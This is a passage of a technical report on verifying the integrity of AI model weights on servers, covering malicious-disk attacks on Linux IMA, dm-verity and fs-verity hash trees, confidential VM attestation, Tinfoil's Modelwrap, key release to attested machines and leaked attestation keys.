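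Some loaders open every shard before loading any tensors, for example to read all the headers. By the time the kernel has hashed shard 30, the page cache holds only shards 11 to 30, so Linux has to read shard 1 from the disk again when the loader needs it. If Linux always discards the oldest contents first, it discards shard 11 to make room. Shards 2 to 10 then push out shards 12 to 20, so shard 11 is no longer in the cache when the loader reaches it. If this continues, all 30 shards come from a second read that the kernel did not hash, even though two thirds of the model would fit in memory. Linux does not follow a strict oldest-first rule, so in practice some of the hashed contents would probably stay in the cache.

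The restart case can occur even if memory doesn't run short during loading. Suppose the server loads the model correctly, runs for a week, then crashes and restarts without a reboot. By then, other programs have used the memory and the cached shards are gone. If IMA's record of each shard is still in kernel memory, the new process reads the shards from disk and IMA doesn't hash them again, as in the cleared-cache experiment but with a bigger file. Linux may have dropped those records too, in which case it hashes the shards again, but an operator can't count on that.

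Memory-mapped weights also resemble the code section, for which the attack worked at any size. Linux can discard pages of program code, or of weights mapped for reading, because it can fetch them again from the file.

One difficulty for the attacker is that the disk has to distinguish the read used for hashing from the one that loads the model. If it returns the altered contents to the hashing read, their hash goes into the log and exposes the change. Bohling and colleagues found that Linux sometimes made an unexpected extra read of the target area when it mounted the disk. A model's shards are easy to find on a disk, though, because they are very large and begin with a readable header.

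Bohling and colleagues concede that the attack is outside the scope of IMA's original design, which assumed storage could be trusted. They still consider it a concern because people have tampered with drives at the factory, in transit and during maintenance. For AI servers, the more obvious potential attacker is a cloud provider, which could modify the program that runs its customers' virtual machines, as they did with QEMU. An administrator with root access can get a similar effect by writing to the raw disk device under a mounted file system, unless the kernel forbids such writes. IMA ignores raw devices, so it records no violation.

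One of the three defences Bohling and colleagues suggest is authenticated encryption of the disk, with a key that the disk doesn't have. The disk can still damage data but cannot produce a valid altered block.

A second idea, proposed but not built, is for the kernel to store the hashes of a small random sample of blocks and reread those blocks later. A 500 GB model has about 122 million blocks of 4,096 bytes. If the disk alters a 17 MB tensor, which is about 4,150 blocks, rereading 100,000 random blocks (roughly 0.4 GB) would find an altered one about 97% of the time. If the disk alters only ten blocks, the chance falls below 1%.

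The third method is to check every block against an approved hash each time it is read from disk. This closes this gap wherever the second read happens, and dm-verity and fs-verity both work this way.

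## Checking every block as it is read

A disk can return false data undetected on a second read because the kernel has only one hash for the whole 17 GB shard. Checking a single block against that hash would mean reading the other four million blocks too. To check blocks one at a time, the kernel needs an approved hash for each one and a way to trust the list of hashes. A Merkle tree provides both.

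### A hash tree over 140 GB

A 140 GB model fills 34,179,688 blocks of 4,096 bytes, and SHA-256 produces a 32-byte hash for each block. Since 128 hashes fit in one block, the hashes of the data fill another 267,029 blocks. Hashing those blocks gives a shorter list, which fills 2,087 blocks. This repeats until a single block remains, and the hash of that block is the root hash.

| Level | Blocks | Size | Data covered by one block |
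|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 34,179,688 | 140 GB | 4 kB |
| 1 | 267,029 | 1.09 GB | 524 kB |
| 2 | 2,087 | 8.5 MB | 67 MB |
| 3 | 17 | 70 kB | 8.6 GB |
| 4 | 1 | 4 kB | the whole model |

The four hash levels take up 1.10 GB, or 0.8% of the data. Each level is about 128 times smaller than the one below, so for any large file the total approaches 1/128 + 1/128² + …, or 1/127 of the file's size. Kimi K3, at 1.56 TB, would need about 12 GB of hashes.

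Linux groups hashes by 128, so its Merkle tree for this model needs four levels, while a tree that joined hashes in pairs would need 26. Introductions to Merkle trees often describe the paired version, as does Tinfoil (2026), a company that serves AI models from confidential virtual machines.

Changing one parameter changes the hash of its block, which changes a block at level 1, and so on up to the root. The 32-byte root hash therefore commits to all 140 GB, as an ordinary SHA-256 hash would.

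The tree has to stay on disk next to the data. The Linux kernel documentation's *fs-verity* explains that if only the root were stored, the kernel would have to hash the whole file to check the first byte anyone read. If the tree were kept only in memory, then each time the kernel discarded a hash block to free memory, it would later have to rebuild that block from the data underneath. For one level 3 block here, that means reading 8.6 GB.

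### One read, step by step

Suppose the server asks for data block 20,000,037, about 82 GB into the model, and nothing is cached. All positions here count from zero.

1. The kernel reads the data block and works out which hash blocks lie above it: block 156,250 at level 1, block 1,220 at level 2, block 9 at level 3, and the single block at level 4.
2. It reads these four blocks from the disk.
3. It hashes the level 4 block and compares the result with the root hash, which it holds in memory.
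4. It hashes the level 3 block and compares the result with entry 9 of the level 4 block.
5. It checks the level 2 block against entry 68 of the level 3 block, and the level 1 block against entry 90 of the level 2 block.
6. It hashes the data block and compares the result with entry 37 of the level 1 block. Only then does the server get the data.

That is five hashes to accept one block. The next 90 blocks need only one each, because their hashes are entries 38 to 127 of a level 1 block that the kernel has already checked. Block 20,000,128 needs two, since it starts a new level 1 block. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the kernel climbs the tree only until it meets a hash block it has already verified. In sequential reading, the first hash block it looks at is already verified 127 times out of 128.

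Reading the entire model in order takes about 34.4 million hashes for 34.2 million data blocks. Scattered reads have more overhead because each may need a level 1 block that has not been read yet, which doubles the data fetched from disk. Loaders that read whole tensors have only slightly more overhead than reading the model in order.

Blocks are also independent, so several processor cores can check different blocks of the same shard at once. An ordinary SHA-256 hash does not allow this. Even so, Tinfoil measured loading times about 80% longer with dm-verity on a fast disk.

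If a hash does not match, the kernel withholds the block. A program that reads the file normally gets an input/output error. A program that has memory-mapped the file gets a SIGBUS signal, which normally kills it. Serving software commonly memory-maps its weights, so an altered layer will often cause a crash with no mention of integrity. The hash check can't distinguish tampering from a failing drive, because both produce a block with the wrong hash.

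The error also comes late. If somebody altered the last tensor of the last shard, the server loads everything before it and then fails. If the server computes directly from mapped files, it could fail weeks after starting, when Linux rereads a block it had evicted from memory.

### dm-verity: a whole read-only disk

dm-verity applies this tree to a complete disk or partition. It is part of the device mapper, a Linux layer that presents one storage device on top of another. A program opens files on the upper device as usual, and dm-verity checks each block that comes up from the lower one. The file system and the serving program need no changes. Android phones have checked their system partitions this way since 2013, according to Tinfoil.

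The administrator describes the device to the kernel in one line, whose fields the Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* lists. For a disk the size of the example model it might read:

```
1 /dev/nvme1n1 /dev/nvme2n1 4096 4096 34179688 1 sha256 <root hash> <salt>
```

The first 1 is the version of the hash format. It is followed by the data disk, the hash disk that holds the tree, the two block sizes and the number of data blocks. The second 1 is the block of the hash disk where the tree starts, counting from 0. Block 0 holds a header, which ordinary programs check and the kernel never reads. The salt is an optional value that the kernel adds to every block before hashing. A real disk would have somewhat more than 34,179,688 blocks, because the file system also takes up space.

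The 32-byte root hash covers everything on the disk, including file names, directories, the shard index, the adapters and the chat template, so it identifies the exact set of files that somebody approved. This rules out the substitutions that IMA appraisal allows. Renaming an old shard 12 to pass as the new one, mixing shards from two signed releases, or adding a 97th shard would change blocks that hold directory data, and those blocks would no longer match the root hash.

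The drawback is that the disk is read-only, so installing a new adapter means building a new image with a new root hash or putting the adapter on a second disk.

The kernel accepts whatever root hash the administrator supplies, so dm-verity is only as good as the source of that value. Root can set up a different disk with its own, perfectly consistent tree. For an outsider to rely on the check, the root hash has to appear in evidence that root cannot rewrite. One route is the kernel's command line, provided that the machine's boot measurements cover it. On a running IMA host, the device mapper can also pass its settings to the event log, under a rule such as:

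```
measure func=CRITICAL_DATA label=device-mapper template=ima-buf
```

The verifier should read the rest of the dm-verity settings as well as the root hash, because one optional setting, `ignore_corruption`, makes dm-verity log a bad block and return it anyway.

### fs-verity: one file on a writable disk

Many operators keep several models on one disk and add or delete them as needed, which a read-only image does not allow. fs-verity builds a separate tree for each file. With the `fsverity` command-line tool, preparing shard 12 and then asking for its digest takes two steps:

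```
fsverity enable model-00012-of-00096.safetensors
fsverity measure model-00012-of-00096.safetensors
```

The first command makes the kernel read the whole shard, build the tree and store it. For a 17 GB shard, this takes about 17 seconds at 1 GB per second, and the tree adds 134 MB. On ext4, a common Linux file system, the tree sits past the end of the file, where programs cannot see it, so the shard's apparent size does not change. The command fails if any process has the file open for writing, and nobody can open it for writing while the kernel builds the tree. Interrupting the command leaves the file unchanged.

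From then on the contents are read-only for everyone, including root. Attempts to write to the file or truncate it fail with "Operation not permitted". This prevents the violations described earlier, in which one program writes to a shard while another reads it, as well as the truncation trick that IMA missed until August 2026. Administrators can still rename or delete the file and change its owner, permissions and extended attributes, so they can attach a signature later.

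The second command returns the digest in constant time, whether the file is 7 kB or 17 GB, because the kernel only looks up a value it already has. The kernel hashes the data later, when a program reads it.

#### What the digest covers

The fs-verity digest is not the root hash, and it is not the ordinary SHA-256 hash of the file. The kernel computes it over a 256-byte structure:

```
digest = H(version, algorithm, block size, salt size, file size, root hash, salt)
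```

The root hash alone would be ambiguous. If somebody saved the top hash block of a 17 GB shard as a separate file, that 4 kB, single-block file would have the same root hash as the shard. Including the file size distinguishes the two.

A verifier cannot compare an fs-verity digest with the SHA-256 hashes a model's publisher lists. Somebody has to compute the digests from a trusted copy of the files, and everyone has to use the same settings, because a different salt or block size gives a different digest for identical weights. Before Linux 6.3, the block size had to equal the machine's memory page size, so a server with 64 KB pages could not produce the digest that a server with 4 KB pages gave for the same shard. Smaller blocks also make the hash tree larger. With 1 KB blocks, only 32 hashes fit in each block, and the tree for a 140 GB model takes about 4.5 GB.

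If the file system encrypts the shard, fs-verity checks the decrypted contents, so the digest is the same on every machine even though each machine's disk holds different encrypted bytes.

Copying a file loses the protection, so when an operator copies a shard to another server, the kernel there has to build the tree again. According to the Linux kernel documentation, fs-verity once had a way to install ready-made trees, but the developers dropped it to keep the interface simple. A tool that builds a complete ext4 disk image can still include existing trees.

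#### Direct reads

fs-verity checks data as it enters the page cache, so a fast loader that opens files with O_DIRECT would avoid the check. The kernel handles this by quietly treating direct reads of such a file as ordinary ones. The loader works and gets checked data, but it loses the speed it was designed for, since every byte passes through main memory again. fs-verity also does not support DAX, which lets programs address persistent memory as if it were the file.

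An operator who wants both direct reads and block checking can use dm-verity. It works below the file system and checks every read from the disk, including direct ones.

### Which file systems support it

fs-verity works on ext4 and f2fs since Linux 5.4 and on btrfs since Linux 5.15. An ext4 disk also needs its "verity" feature switched on, either when somebody formats it or later with the `tune2fs` tool.

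All three are local file systems. fs-verity cannot protect weights on an NFS share, a FUSE mount of object storage or a tmpfs. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the design does not exclude remote file systems, but nobody has added support to one.

Linux 7.2 does not support fs-verity on XFS. Albershteyn (2026) posted the tenth version of a set of patches to add it, *fs-verity support for XFS with post EOF merkle tree*, on 20 May. Linux 7.2 includes only shared code that XFS would need, added by a pull request from Brauner (2026), *vfs iomap*. A commit in the Linux kernel stable tree's *kernel/linux.git/fs/verity, branch v7.2.2* (2026) leaves the rest to "a subsequent xfs patch". The patches were still going through automated testing on 11 July, according to a log in syzbot's *AI Trajectory* (2026). The earliest kernel that could include them is therefore Linux 7.3, which came out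 on 18 October according to Open Source Watch's *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever*. An operator with weights on XFS should test whether `fsverity enable` works before relying on it. dm-verity already works with XFS because it does not depend on the file system above it.

### Recording and requiring the digest with IMA

On its own, fs-verity detects only accidental corruption. An attacker who edits a detached disk can alter the shard, build a new hash tree over it and store a new digest, and the kernel will accept the altered shard. Detecting this requires comparing the digest with an approved one.

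The serving program could do this itself before loading. The kernel also has a built-in signature check for fs-verity, but the Linux kernel documentation advises great care with it. The check does not require any file to have fs-verity, root can add keys to its keyring, and every key applies to every file. An older edition also notes that the check does not stop anyone from swapping two signed files.

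IMA fits weights better, because a rule can ask for the fs-verity digest in place of a full file hash. For the model disk used in the earlier examples, the rule would be:

```
measure func=FILE_CHECK digest_type=verity mask=^MAY_READ fsuuid=3f6c1a52-90de-4b7e-a1c4-5d2e8b07f913 template=ima-ngv2
```

The log line then shows the kind of digest in front of the algorithm, here with invented and shortened hashes:

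```
10 7d03…e2 ima-ngv2 verity:sha256:c81a…5f /srv/models/k3/model-00012-of-00096.safetensors
```

Opening a shard takes almost no time because IMA no longer reads it. On setups where IMA measures a file again at every open, the repeat measurements also take almost no time. The check that makes IMA log a line of zeros for O_DIRECT opens should not apply, because it is in the function that hashes whole files.

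Under this rule, a program can still open a file on that disk that has no fs-verity tree, and the log then has no digest for its contents. A verifier should require a `verity:` entry with an approved digest for every expected file and treat anything else from that disk as a failure.

To have the kernel refuse such files, the administrator adds an appraisal rule:

```
appraise func=FILE_CHECK digest_type=verity fsuuid=3f6c1a52-90de-4b7e-a1c4-5d2e8b07f913 appraise_type=sigv3
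```

The `sigv3` option requires a version 3 signature. Until 2026 it worked only with `digest_type=verity`, as documented in the Linux kernel's policy reference for Linux 6.19. A commit to the Linux kernel by Zohar on 1 April 2026 let rules require `sigv3` for any file. If an administrator forgets `digest_type=verity` on a kernel with this change, the rule is still valid, but it requires a version 3 signature over an ordinary hash, and the kernel again reads all 17 GB before the open completes.

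Under the appraisal rule, the kernel blocks programs from opening a shard that has no fs-verity digest, but a program must open the shard for reading to enable fs-verity. Preparing the files on another disk and copying them over does not help, because copying drops the Merkle tree. The operator can instead prepare the disk on a machine where the rule is not in force, sign the digests there, and then attach the disk to the server. The configuration and index files need the same preparation because the rule covers them too.

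### What happens to a disk that lies

Bohling and colleagues' malicious disk had to return the original data during the kernel's hashing pass. With either kind of verity, the kernel makes no such pass at load time for the disk to recognise. In the notation used earlier for the measure-to-use gap, the kernel now checks the contents F_b(r_b) when it reads them, so what the disk returned at m_b no longer matters.

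In the earlier example of a 500 GB model on a server with 340 GB of free memory, the kernel would now check each block of the second read against the tree, and the load would fail at the first altered block. The same applies when a server crashes and restarts a week later with an empty page cache, and when root writes to the raw disk underneath the file system.

The disk could also return an altered data block together with a level 1 tree block that contains the matching hash. That level 1 block would then have the wrong hash itself, so the disk would have to forge every level up to the root hash, which it cannot change because the kernel keeps its copy in memory. The disk could also present part of a shard as a hole, a range that the file system doesn't store and fills with zeros when it is read. File systems with fs-verity check those zeros against the tree too.

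When no program is using the shard, Linux may drop its inode from memory, along with the fs-verity digest and IMA's record of having measured the file. The disk could then supply a different tree with a different digest the next time the file is opened. IMA would have no earlier result to reuse, so it would log the new digest or refuse the file.

Tinfoil gives the same threat as its reason for choosing dm-verity over signed model files alone.

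### What a check at read time leaves open

Root can still choose what the server reads by mounting another disk over the model directory, deleting a protected shard and putting an ordinary file in its place, or starting dm-verity with the root hash of a different model. fs-verity alone detects none of these changes. IMA rules tied to the weights disk detect the replaced shard, but not a disk mounted over the directory or weights streamed over the network.

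Signed fs-verity digests also have the same limits as signed hashes, so an old release, or an old shard under a new name, still passes appraisal.

With fs-verity, the log is in one respect weaker evidence that the disk holds the model. The kernel must read all 17 GB of a shard for IMA to hash it, but it reads only a 256-byte structure to record an fs-verity digest. An operator who edits a disk by hand could create a file of the right size, mark it as an fs-verity file and attach the genuine shard's structure. The kernel would then log the approved digest even though the disk held none of the model. The forgery would be detected only when a program tried to read the weights. It takes less time than running a checksum tool over the real files and needs no copy of them.

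The verifier therefore learns which bytes the kernel would accept from that path, and must establish separately that the server loaded them. If the server did, each block was correct when it entered memory. Linux does not check the block again while it stays in the page cache, and neither dm-verity nor fs-verity covers the copies the loader makes in its own memory or on the GPU.

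## Tying weights to the attestation of a confidential virtual machine

With dm-verity, a server reads only blocks that match a root hash, but on an ordinary server the operator chooses that hash and controls the kernel that enforces it. A confidential virtual machine removes the operator's control over both. The processor shields the virtual machine's memory from the host and signs a statement of the software it started with, which an outsider can check.

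### What the processor protects and signs

A hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines on a host, can normally read and change all of their memory. In a confidential VM, the processor encrypts that memory and keeps out the hypervisor and the host's administrators. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), the hardware also disables breakpoints and other debugging features, which the host could use to watch or alter a running program.

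The host still chooses which image to start, and that image could contain a back door. To make this detectable, the hardware hashes the VM's initial contents before the VM runs its first instruction, producing the launch measurement. Software in the VM can later request a signed attestation report containing this measurement, which a verifier compares with a reference value.

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how Intel's processors produce the report. The processor attaches a code that only it can compute, and the host passes both to the quoting enclave, a separate protected program that checks the code and signs the report. If the host changes anything on the way, the code no longer matches.

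Besides the launch measurement, the signed report has room for other values, which differ in who sets them and when:

| Content | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch measurement | MRTD | MEASUREMENT | The hardware, at launch |
| Configuration value | MRCONFIGID | HOST_DATA | The host, at launch |
| Run-time registers | RTMR0 to RTMR3 | None (a virtual TPM can fill the role) | Software in the VM, by extending |
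| Report data | REPORTDATA | REPORT_DATA | Software in the VM, for each report |

A TPM extends its registers with whatever hash the software sends it, but the hardware computes a confidential VM's launch measurement itself from the memory contents. No program inside the VM can influence this measurement, because none has started yet.

### The launch measurement comes before the weights

A server reads model weights from disk after it has booted, too late for the launch measurement to cover them, so the measurement is the same whichever model the server loads. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend writing the protected program as a generic loader that works for many models, so servers running different models would normally have the same launch measurement.

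The disk also belongs to the host and lies outside the protected memory, so the host can mount the same two-read attack as Bohling and colleagues.

Building the weights into the VM image would bring them under the launch measurement. Tinfoil rejected this because most of an image is infrastructure that all models share, and a separate weights disk lets the company maintain one image for all of them. Operators can instead hash the weights inside the VM after it boots, include a root hash of the weights in what the hardware measures at launch, or encrypt the weights and give the key only to a VM that has passed attestation.

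### Hashing the weights at startup

In the first method, startup code inside the VM reads the weights, hashes them and puts the hash in signed evidence. Imamura lists three places to put it: the report data, a run-time register or an IMA log. The verifier trusts the hash because the launch measurement identifies the code that computed it.

Tying the weights to a confidential VM's attestation removes a weakness of IMA on ordinary servers, where an operator with root access can extend PCR 10 with the published hashes of a model the server never held. If the VM image allows no logins and runs only its own startup code, the operator has no root access. Outsiders can verify this only if the image's source is public and anyone can rebuild it and get the same measurement.

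The order of operations decides whether the hash means anything, because the startup code must hash the same copy that the loader uses. A safe procedure is:

1. Copy a shard from the disk into the VM's protected memory.
2. Hash that copy.
3. Load the model from the same copy.

The code can load a model larger than the VM's memory one shard at a time, reusing a single buffer. The GPU then holds unchecked weights, so the server must not answer requests until the code has hashed the last shard.

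#### Report data and run-time registers

Software supplies the 64 bytes of report data afresh each time it requests a report. They have to hold the verifier's nonce as well, so the startup code would typically use a hash over several values, such as

```
report data = H(nonce || hash of weights || server's public key)
```

Any program in the VM that can request a report can choose this value. If an attacker breaks into the serving program an hour after startup and can request reports from there, they can claim any weights they like.

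Software can only extend a run-time register, as with a PCR, so an attacker who gains control later can add entries but cannot remove the one that the startup code made. TDX has four 48-byte run-time registers, called RTMRs. Arm's and RISC-V's designs for confidential VMs also have run-time registers, according to Ortiz in *tsm*, and the host cannot access them. For SEV-SNP, Imamura describes using a virtual TPM in a part of the VM that is isolated from both the hypervisor and the VM's own operating system.

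Since Linux 6.16, programs in a TDX machine can read and extend the registers as if they were files, according to the Linux kernel documentation (2025). Suppose `manifest.txt` lists the name and hash of every file in the model. The startup code could record it like this:

```
sha384sum manifest.txt | cut -c1-96 | xxd -r -p \
  > /sys/devices/virtual/misc/tdx_guest/measurements/rtmr3:sha384
```

The command hashes the manifest, converts the 96 hexadecimal digits to 48 bytes and writes them to the register file. The kernel extends the register with those bytes, and it returns an error for a write of any other length. If the register started at zero and nothing else has extended it, the verifier expects

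```
RTMR3 = SHA-384(48 zero bytes || SHA-384(manifest.txt))
```

*tsm* (2025), the second version of the patches behind this interface, gives a similar example, in which a program measures a container image into an RTMR before running it.

A reviewer of the first version of *tsm* (Xing, 2025) pointed out that the patches did not keep an event log of extensions. Software that extends a register many times therefore has to keep its own list and supply it with the report. Using a single manifest hash also avoids this difficulty.

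#### Feeding IMA's log into the registers

IMA already keeps such a list, so it could also extend an RTMR. However, IMA was written for TPMs, and a TDX machine may not have one. Intel published kernel changes that make IMA extend RTMR2 instead of PCR 10. A kernel commit in the Linux distribution openEuler adapts IMA to virtCCA, Huawei's confidential VM technology. With this change, IMA bypasses the TPM, uses the launch measurement as its boot entry and extends the first run-time register with each new log entry.

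*IMA Root of Trust (RoT) Framework* (Gong, 2025), a request for comments from June 2025, proposed a general layer that would let IMA in the main Linux kernel use a TPM, TDX or virtCCA. The kernel developer James Bottomley (2025) objected that this would duplicate the kernel's existing interface for confidential VMs, which he said IMA should use instead. A distribution's kernel might not extend RTMRs with IMA's log, which an operator can test by opening a new file and checking whether a register changes. A virtual TPM is simpler where the platform offers one, because IMA then works unmodified.

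In either case the disk is still the host's, so the IMA rules should use fs-verity digests.

#### Trusted Model Environment

In September 2026, Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, presented a full system that hashes weights at startup. It lets several parties who distrust each other put questions to a language model about private data, such as patient notes, without seeing the data. The parties need to know which model is handling their data, so a script hashes the weights once and produces

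```
model evidence = Sign(H(weights), nonce)
```

The hash covers the base model and an adapter that Duddu and He trained to stop the model from repeating private details. A server that left out the adapter would produce a different hash.

Later evidence reuses the hash of the weights, so the system doesn't have to read them again for each question. Requesting a hardware signature every time would also be slow, so the VM generates its own signing key in protected memory and has the hardware attest to the key once. In one of the three applications tested, this reduced signing overhead by a factor of about 24.

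Duddu and He ran the system in a TDX machine with an NVIDIA H100 GPU. Hashing took 58 seconds for Ministral-8B, 59 seconds for OLMo-2-7B and 65 seconds for gemma-2-9b, or about 0.25 to 0.3 GB per second if the weights take up two bytes per parameter. Chantasantitam and colleagues, using the same model of processor, hashed the 15 GB of Llama-3.1-8B in about 27 seconds, or 0.55 GB per second. At these speeds, a single core would take between 47 minutes and more than an hour and a half to hash Kimi K3's 1.56 TB, so a model of that size needs its shards hashed in parallel.

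Duddu and He hash the copy of the parties' private inputs in protected memory, and they check data too large to fit there each time the system reads it. The weights need the same treatment, or the host could switch them between hashing and loading. The models Duddu and He tested fit in the VM's 128 GB of memory.

### Putting the root hash in the launch measurement

With dm-verity, an operator can commit to the weights before anything reads them. The 32-byte root hash fits on the kernel command line, which passes settings to the kernel at boot. If the launch measurement covers the command line, it indirectly covers every block of the weights.

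Tinfoil's open-source tool Modelwrap works this way. The steps below combine the company's blog post with its documentation:

1. Modelwrap downloads a model from Hugging Face at an exact commit hash, checks the files against Hugging Face's checksums and arranges the directory in a standard way, so that anyone who repeats the process gets the same result.
2. It writes the files into an image in EROFS, a read-only Linux file system.
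3. It builds a dm-verity tree over the image, calculates the root hash and packs the image and the tree into one file.
4. Tinfoil enters the root hash in a configuration file, which also lists the VM version and the programs to run, and publishes the file on GitHub.
5. An automated job on GitHub calculates the launch measurement that a VM with this configuration should have. It signs the result and adds it to Sigstore's public log, to which entries can only be added.
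6. At startup, the processor measures the firmware, the kernel, the initial file system and the command line. The startup code checks the configuration file against the hash on the command line, then mounts the weights disk with the root hash from the file.
7. The serving program, vLLM for instance, loads the model as usual, and the kernel refuses any block that does not match.
8. Before a customer's program sends any data, Tinfoil's client software obtains the signed report and checks its certificates back to the processor maker. It compares the measurement with the published one and confirms that the connection ends inside the attested VM.

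The blog post puts the root hash itself on the command line. Tinfoil's documentation describes a longer chain, with the hash of the configuration file on the command line and the root hash inside the file:

```
launch measurement → command line → hash of configuration file
                   → root hash → every block of the weights
```

Both versions give the same assurance, but an auditor has to follow the extra step to find the root hash.

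Unlike hashing at startup, this method has the kernel keep checking the weights for as long as the VM runs. The earlier objections to dm-verity on a server controlled by its operator also no longer apply. Root could still set up a second disk with another root hash or turn on `ignore_corruption`, but in this VM only the measured software has root access, and an auditor can read what that software does.

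The client's automatic check shows only that the VM matches a release that Tinfoil published. To confirm that the release contains the original Kimi K2 weights, for example, someone has to run Modelwrap on the Hugging Face commit and compare root hashes. Most customers will rely on someone else having done this. Changing the weights would require a new, publicly visible release, but a client that accepts the newest release would accept the change.

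#### What it costs

In Tinfoil's own tests of Modelwrap, the hash tree added the expected 0.8% to storage. Building the image took 5 seconds for Gemma 3 270M (549 MB), just over 4 minutes for GPT-OSS-120B (183 GB) and 13 minutes 25 seconds for Kimi K2 (554 GB). The operator builds the image once per model release.

The 80% longer loading time mentioned earlier is the worst case, with nothing in the page cache. Tinfoil expected a gain of roughly 35% from improvements to dm-verity in Linux 6.19 but had not yet adopted them. If that means 35% more throughput, loading would still take about a third longer than without checks. If it means 35% less time, loading would take about a sixth longer. Once the model is in GPU memory, dm-verity has no effect on speed.

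#### Setting the value from outside the image

A commitment can also go in the configuration value that the host sets at launch, rather than on the command line. Confidential Containers, an open-source project for running containers inside confidential VMs, does this. According to Imamura, the host puts the hash of a policy there that lists the permitted container images. Software inside the VM hashes the policy it receives and starts the container only if the hash matches the configuration value.

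An operator could commit to a weights disk in the same way, by putting its root hash in the policy. The host could supply the hash of a different policy, but the hardware would include that value in the signed report, where the verifier would see it. The verifier therefore has to check that the launch measurement belongs to software that enforces the policy and that the configuration value is the hash of the right policy. Changing the model then does not change the launch measurement, so one approved image can be used with many models.

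### Releasing the key only to an attested machine

A company that keeps its weights secret has a different worry, which is that the host will copy them. It can store them encrypted and keep the key in a key management service, a system that holds keys and decides who may use them. Pattern Labs, an AI security company, and Anthropic describe the sequence:

1. The confidential VM starts and copies the encrypted weights in.
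2. It creates a temporary key pair and requests an attestation report that includes the public key.
3. It sends the report to the key service.
4. The key service checks the signature and the measurements against its policy. If they pass, it encrypts the weights key with the VM's public key and sends it back.
5. The VM recovers the weights key and decrypts the weights in protected memory.

The host relays every message but cannot read the weights key, because the private half of the temporary pair never leaves the VM.

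NVIDIA's reference architecture uses the same principle. In NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, the model provider builds an image containing only the inference server and what it needs to start, with remote login disabled. The encrypted weights can be in the image, on attached storage, or in a service that the VM fetches them from after booting. Changing the kernel, a driver, the inference server or any relevant setting alters the measurements, and the key service withholds production keys until somebody approves the new values. NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle* adapts this to Kubernetes, a system for running containers on many machines. There, everyone also has to trust the key service's configuration.

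#### What the weights' owner learns

If the key service works correctly, the owner knows that only approved software on genuine hardware has received the key. The service can also log every release, so the owner can count how many machines hold the model. This assurance depends heavily on where the key service runs:

| Location of the key service | Remaining risk |
|---|---|
| The cloud provider's own service | Anyone who takes over the owner's cloud account can edit the policy and decrypt the weights, and so could the provider |
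| A machine the owner runs | The owner has to secure the machine and write a correct attestation check |
| Inside a confidential VM | The key never leaves protected memory, but the service may have nowhere to store it across restarts |

If the owner retires a software image because of a security flaw but leaves its measurement in the policy, an attacker can start the old image, pass attestation, obtain the key and use the flaw to extract the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack. They also warn against releasing keys to machines in debug mode, because an attacker can inspect their memory.

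Encryption hides the weights but does not always protect them from change. Common disk encryption has no integrity check, so the host can overwrite a block and the VM will decrypt it to meaningless numbers. Authenticated encryption detects this, though it may still accept an old block that was once valid. According to Tinfoil's documentation, its writable encrypted disks are not protected against someone restoring an older copy. For private weights, Tinfoil suggests adding encryption to Modelwrap, so that the key keeps the weights secret and the root hash guards against changes.

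#### What a user still doesn't know

Key release gives a customer of the model much less assurance than it gives the owner. If the image is public, the customer can check the launch measurement and confirm that a particular loader is running. But a generic loader will run any weights for which it gets a key, and the owner decides which key to release. To save money, an owner could encrypt a smaller model and release its key to the same approved image, and the launch measurement would not change.

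The customer needs the loader to report what it decrypted, through either a startup hash or a root hash in the measured configuration. Even then, linking a secret model's hash to the model's qualities requires something like Imamura's audit certificates.

### Measuring data that stays outside protected memory

Hashing a copy of the data in protected memory is simple only if the data fits there. Chantasantitam and colleagues faced this problem with training data when building PAL\*M, a system that produces signed evidence about operations on language models, such as which data set a developer used for fine-tuning. Training programs often leave a large data set on disk, map it into memory and read its records in random order, and the host could alter a record any time before the program reads it.

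PAL\*M hashes each record when the program reads it. An extend rule like a PCR's would give a different result for every random order, so the system uses a multiset hash, whose result does not depend on order. In simplified form:

```
total = h(record 1 || 1) × h(record 2 || 2) × … (mod q)
```

Here h turns a record and its position into a number, and q is a large prime, 2,048 bits long in the prototype. Suppose q were 101 and three records gave 7, 12 and 30. Their product is 2,520, and the remainder after dividing by 101 is 96, whatever order the program reads the records in. If the host alters the middle record so that it gives 13, the remainder is 3. Including the position stops the host from returning record 9 when the program asks for record 4.

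A multiset hash needs no hash tree and stores only one number, but it detects a bad block only after the program has read it, whereas dm-verity refuses the block beforehand. The verifier also needs a reference multiset hash. Publishers normally provide an ordinary hash instead, so PAL\*M can sign a statement that both hashes came from the same data.

Each record took about 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds to measure, whatever the operation. This adds little to the total time when the work on each record is heavy. Training GPT-2 on a collection of books took 425 minutes instead of 401, and fine-tuning three larger models took at most 2.3% longer. Calculating statistics over the same books, a light operation, took 577 minutes instead of 332.

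#### Applying it to weights

Chantasantitam and colleagues hashed model weights in the ordinary way in their experiments, assuming the weights fit in memory. They suggest that the multiset hash could also cover weights that stay on disk, but did not test this. Two difficulties follow from their figures and formula.

Measuring a 17 GB shard as 4.15 million records of 4,096 bytes, at 2.3 milliseconds per record, would take more than two and a half hours on one core, so the records would have to be much larger, perhaps whole tensors.

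A server that keeps part of a model on disk also rereads the same weights on every pass through the model, and each reading multiplies them into the total again. In the example with q = 101, the total is 96 after one pass and 25 after two. The verifier would have to know how many passes the server had made, or the server would have to start a new total for each pass. dm-verity avoids both problems for files that never change, so a multiset hash is more useful for data that nobody has packaged in advance.

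### When the hardware's signing key leaks

All these methods rely on attestation keys staying secret, but physical attacks published since 2025 have extracted some of these keys. In TEE.fail, the low-cost demonstration that Imamura cites, Chuang and colleagues placed a device between a server's processor and its DDR5 memory and recovered attestation keys from the traffic.

Anyone with a stolen key can sign a report containing any values. An operator could send a customer the launch measurement of Tinfoil's VM, or an RTMR value matching the approved weights, from an ordinary machine running a different model. The signature would still pass the customer's check. The damage is greater with key release, because a forged report could cause the key service to release the decryption key for the weights, and the owner cannot take back a copied model.

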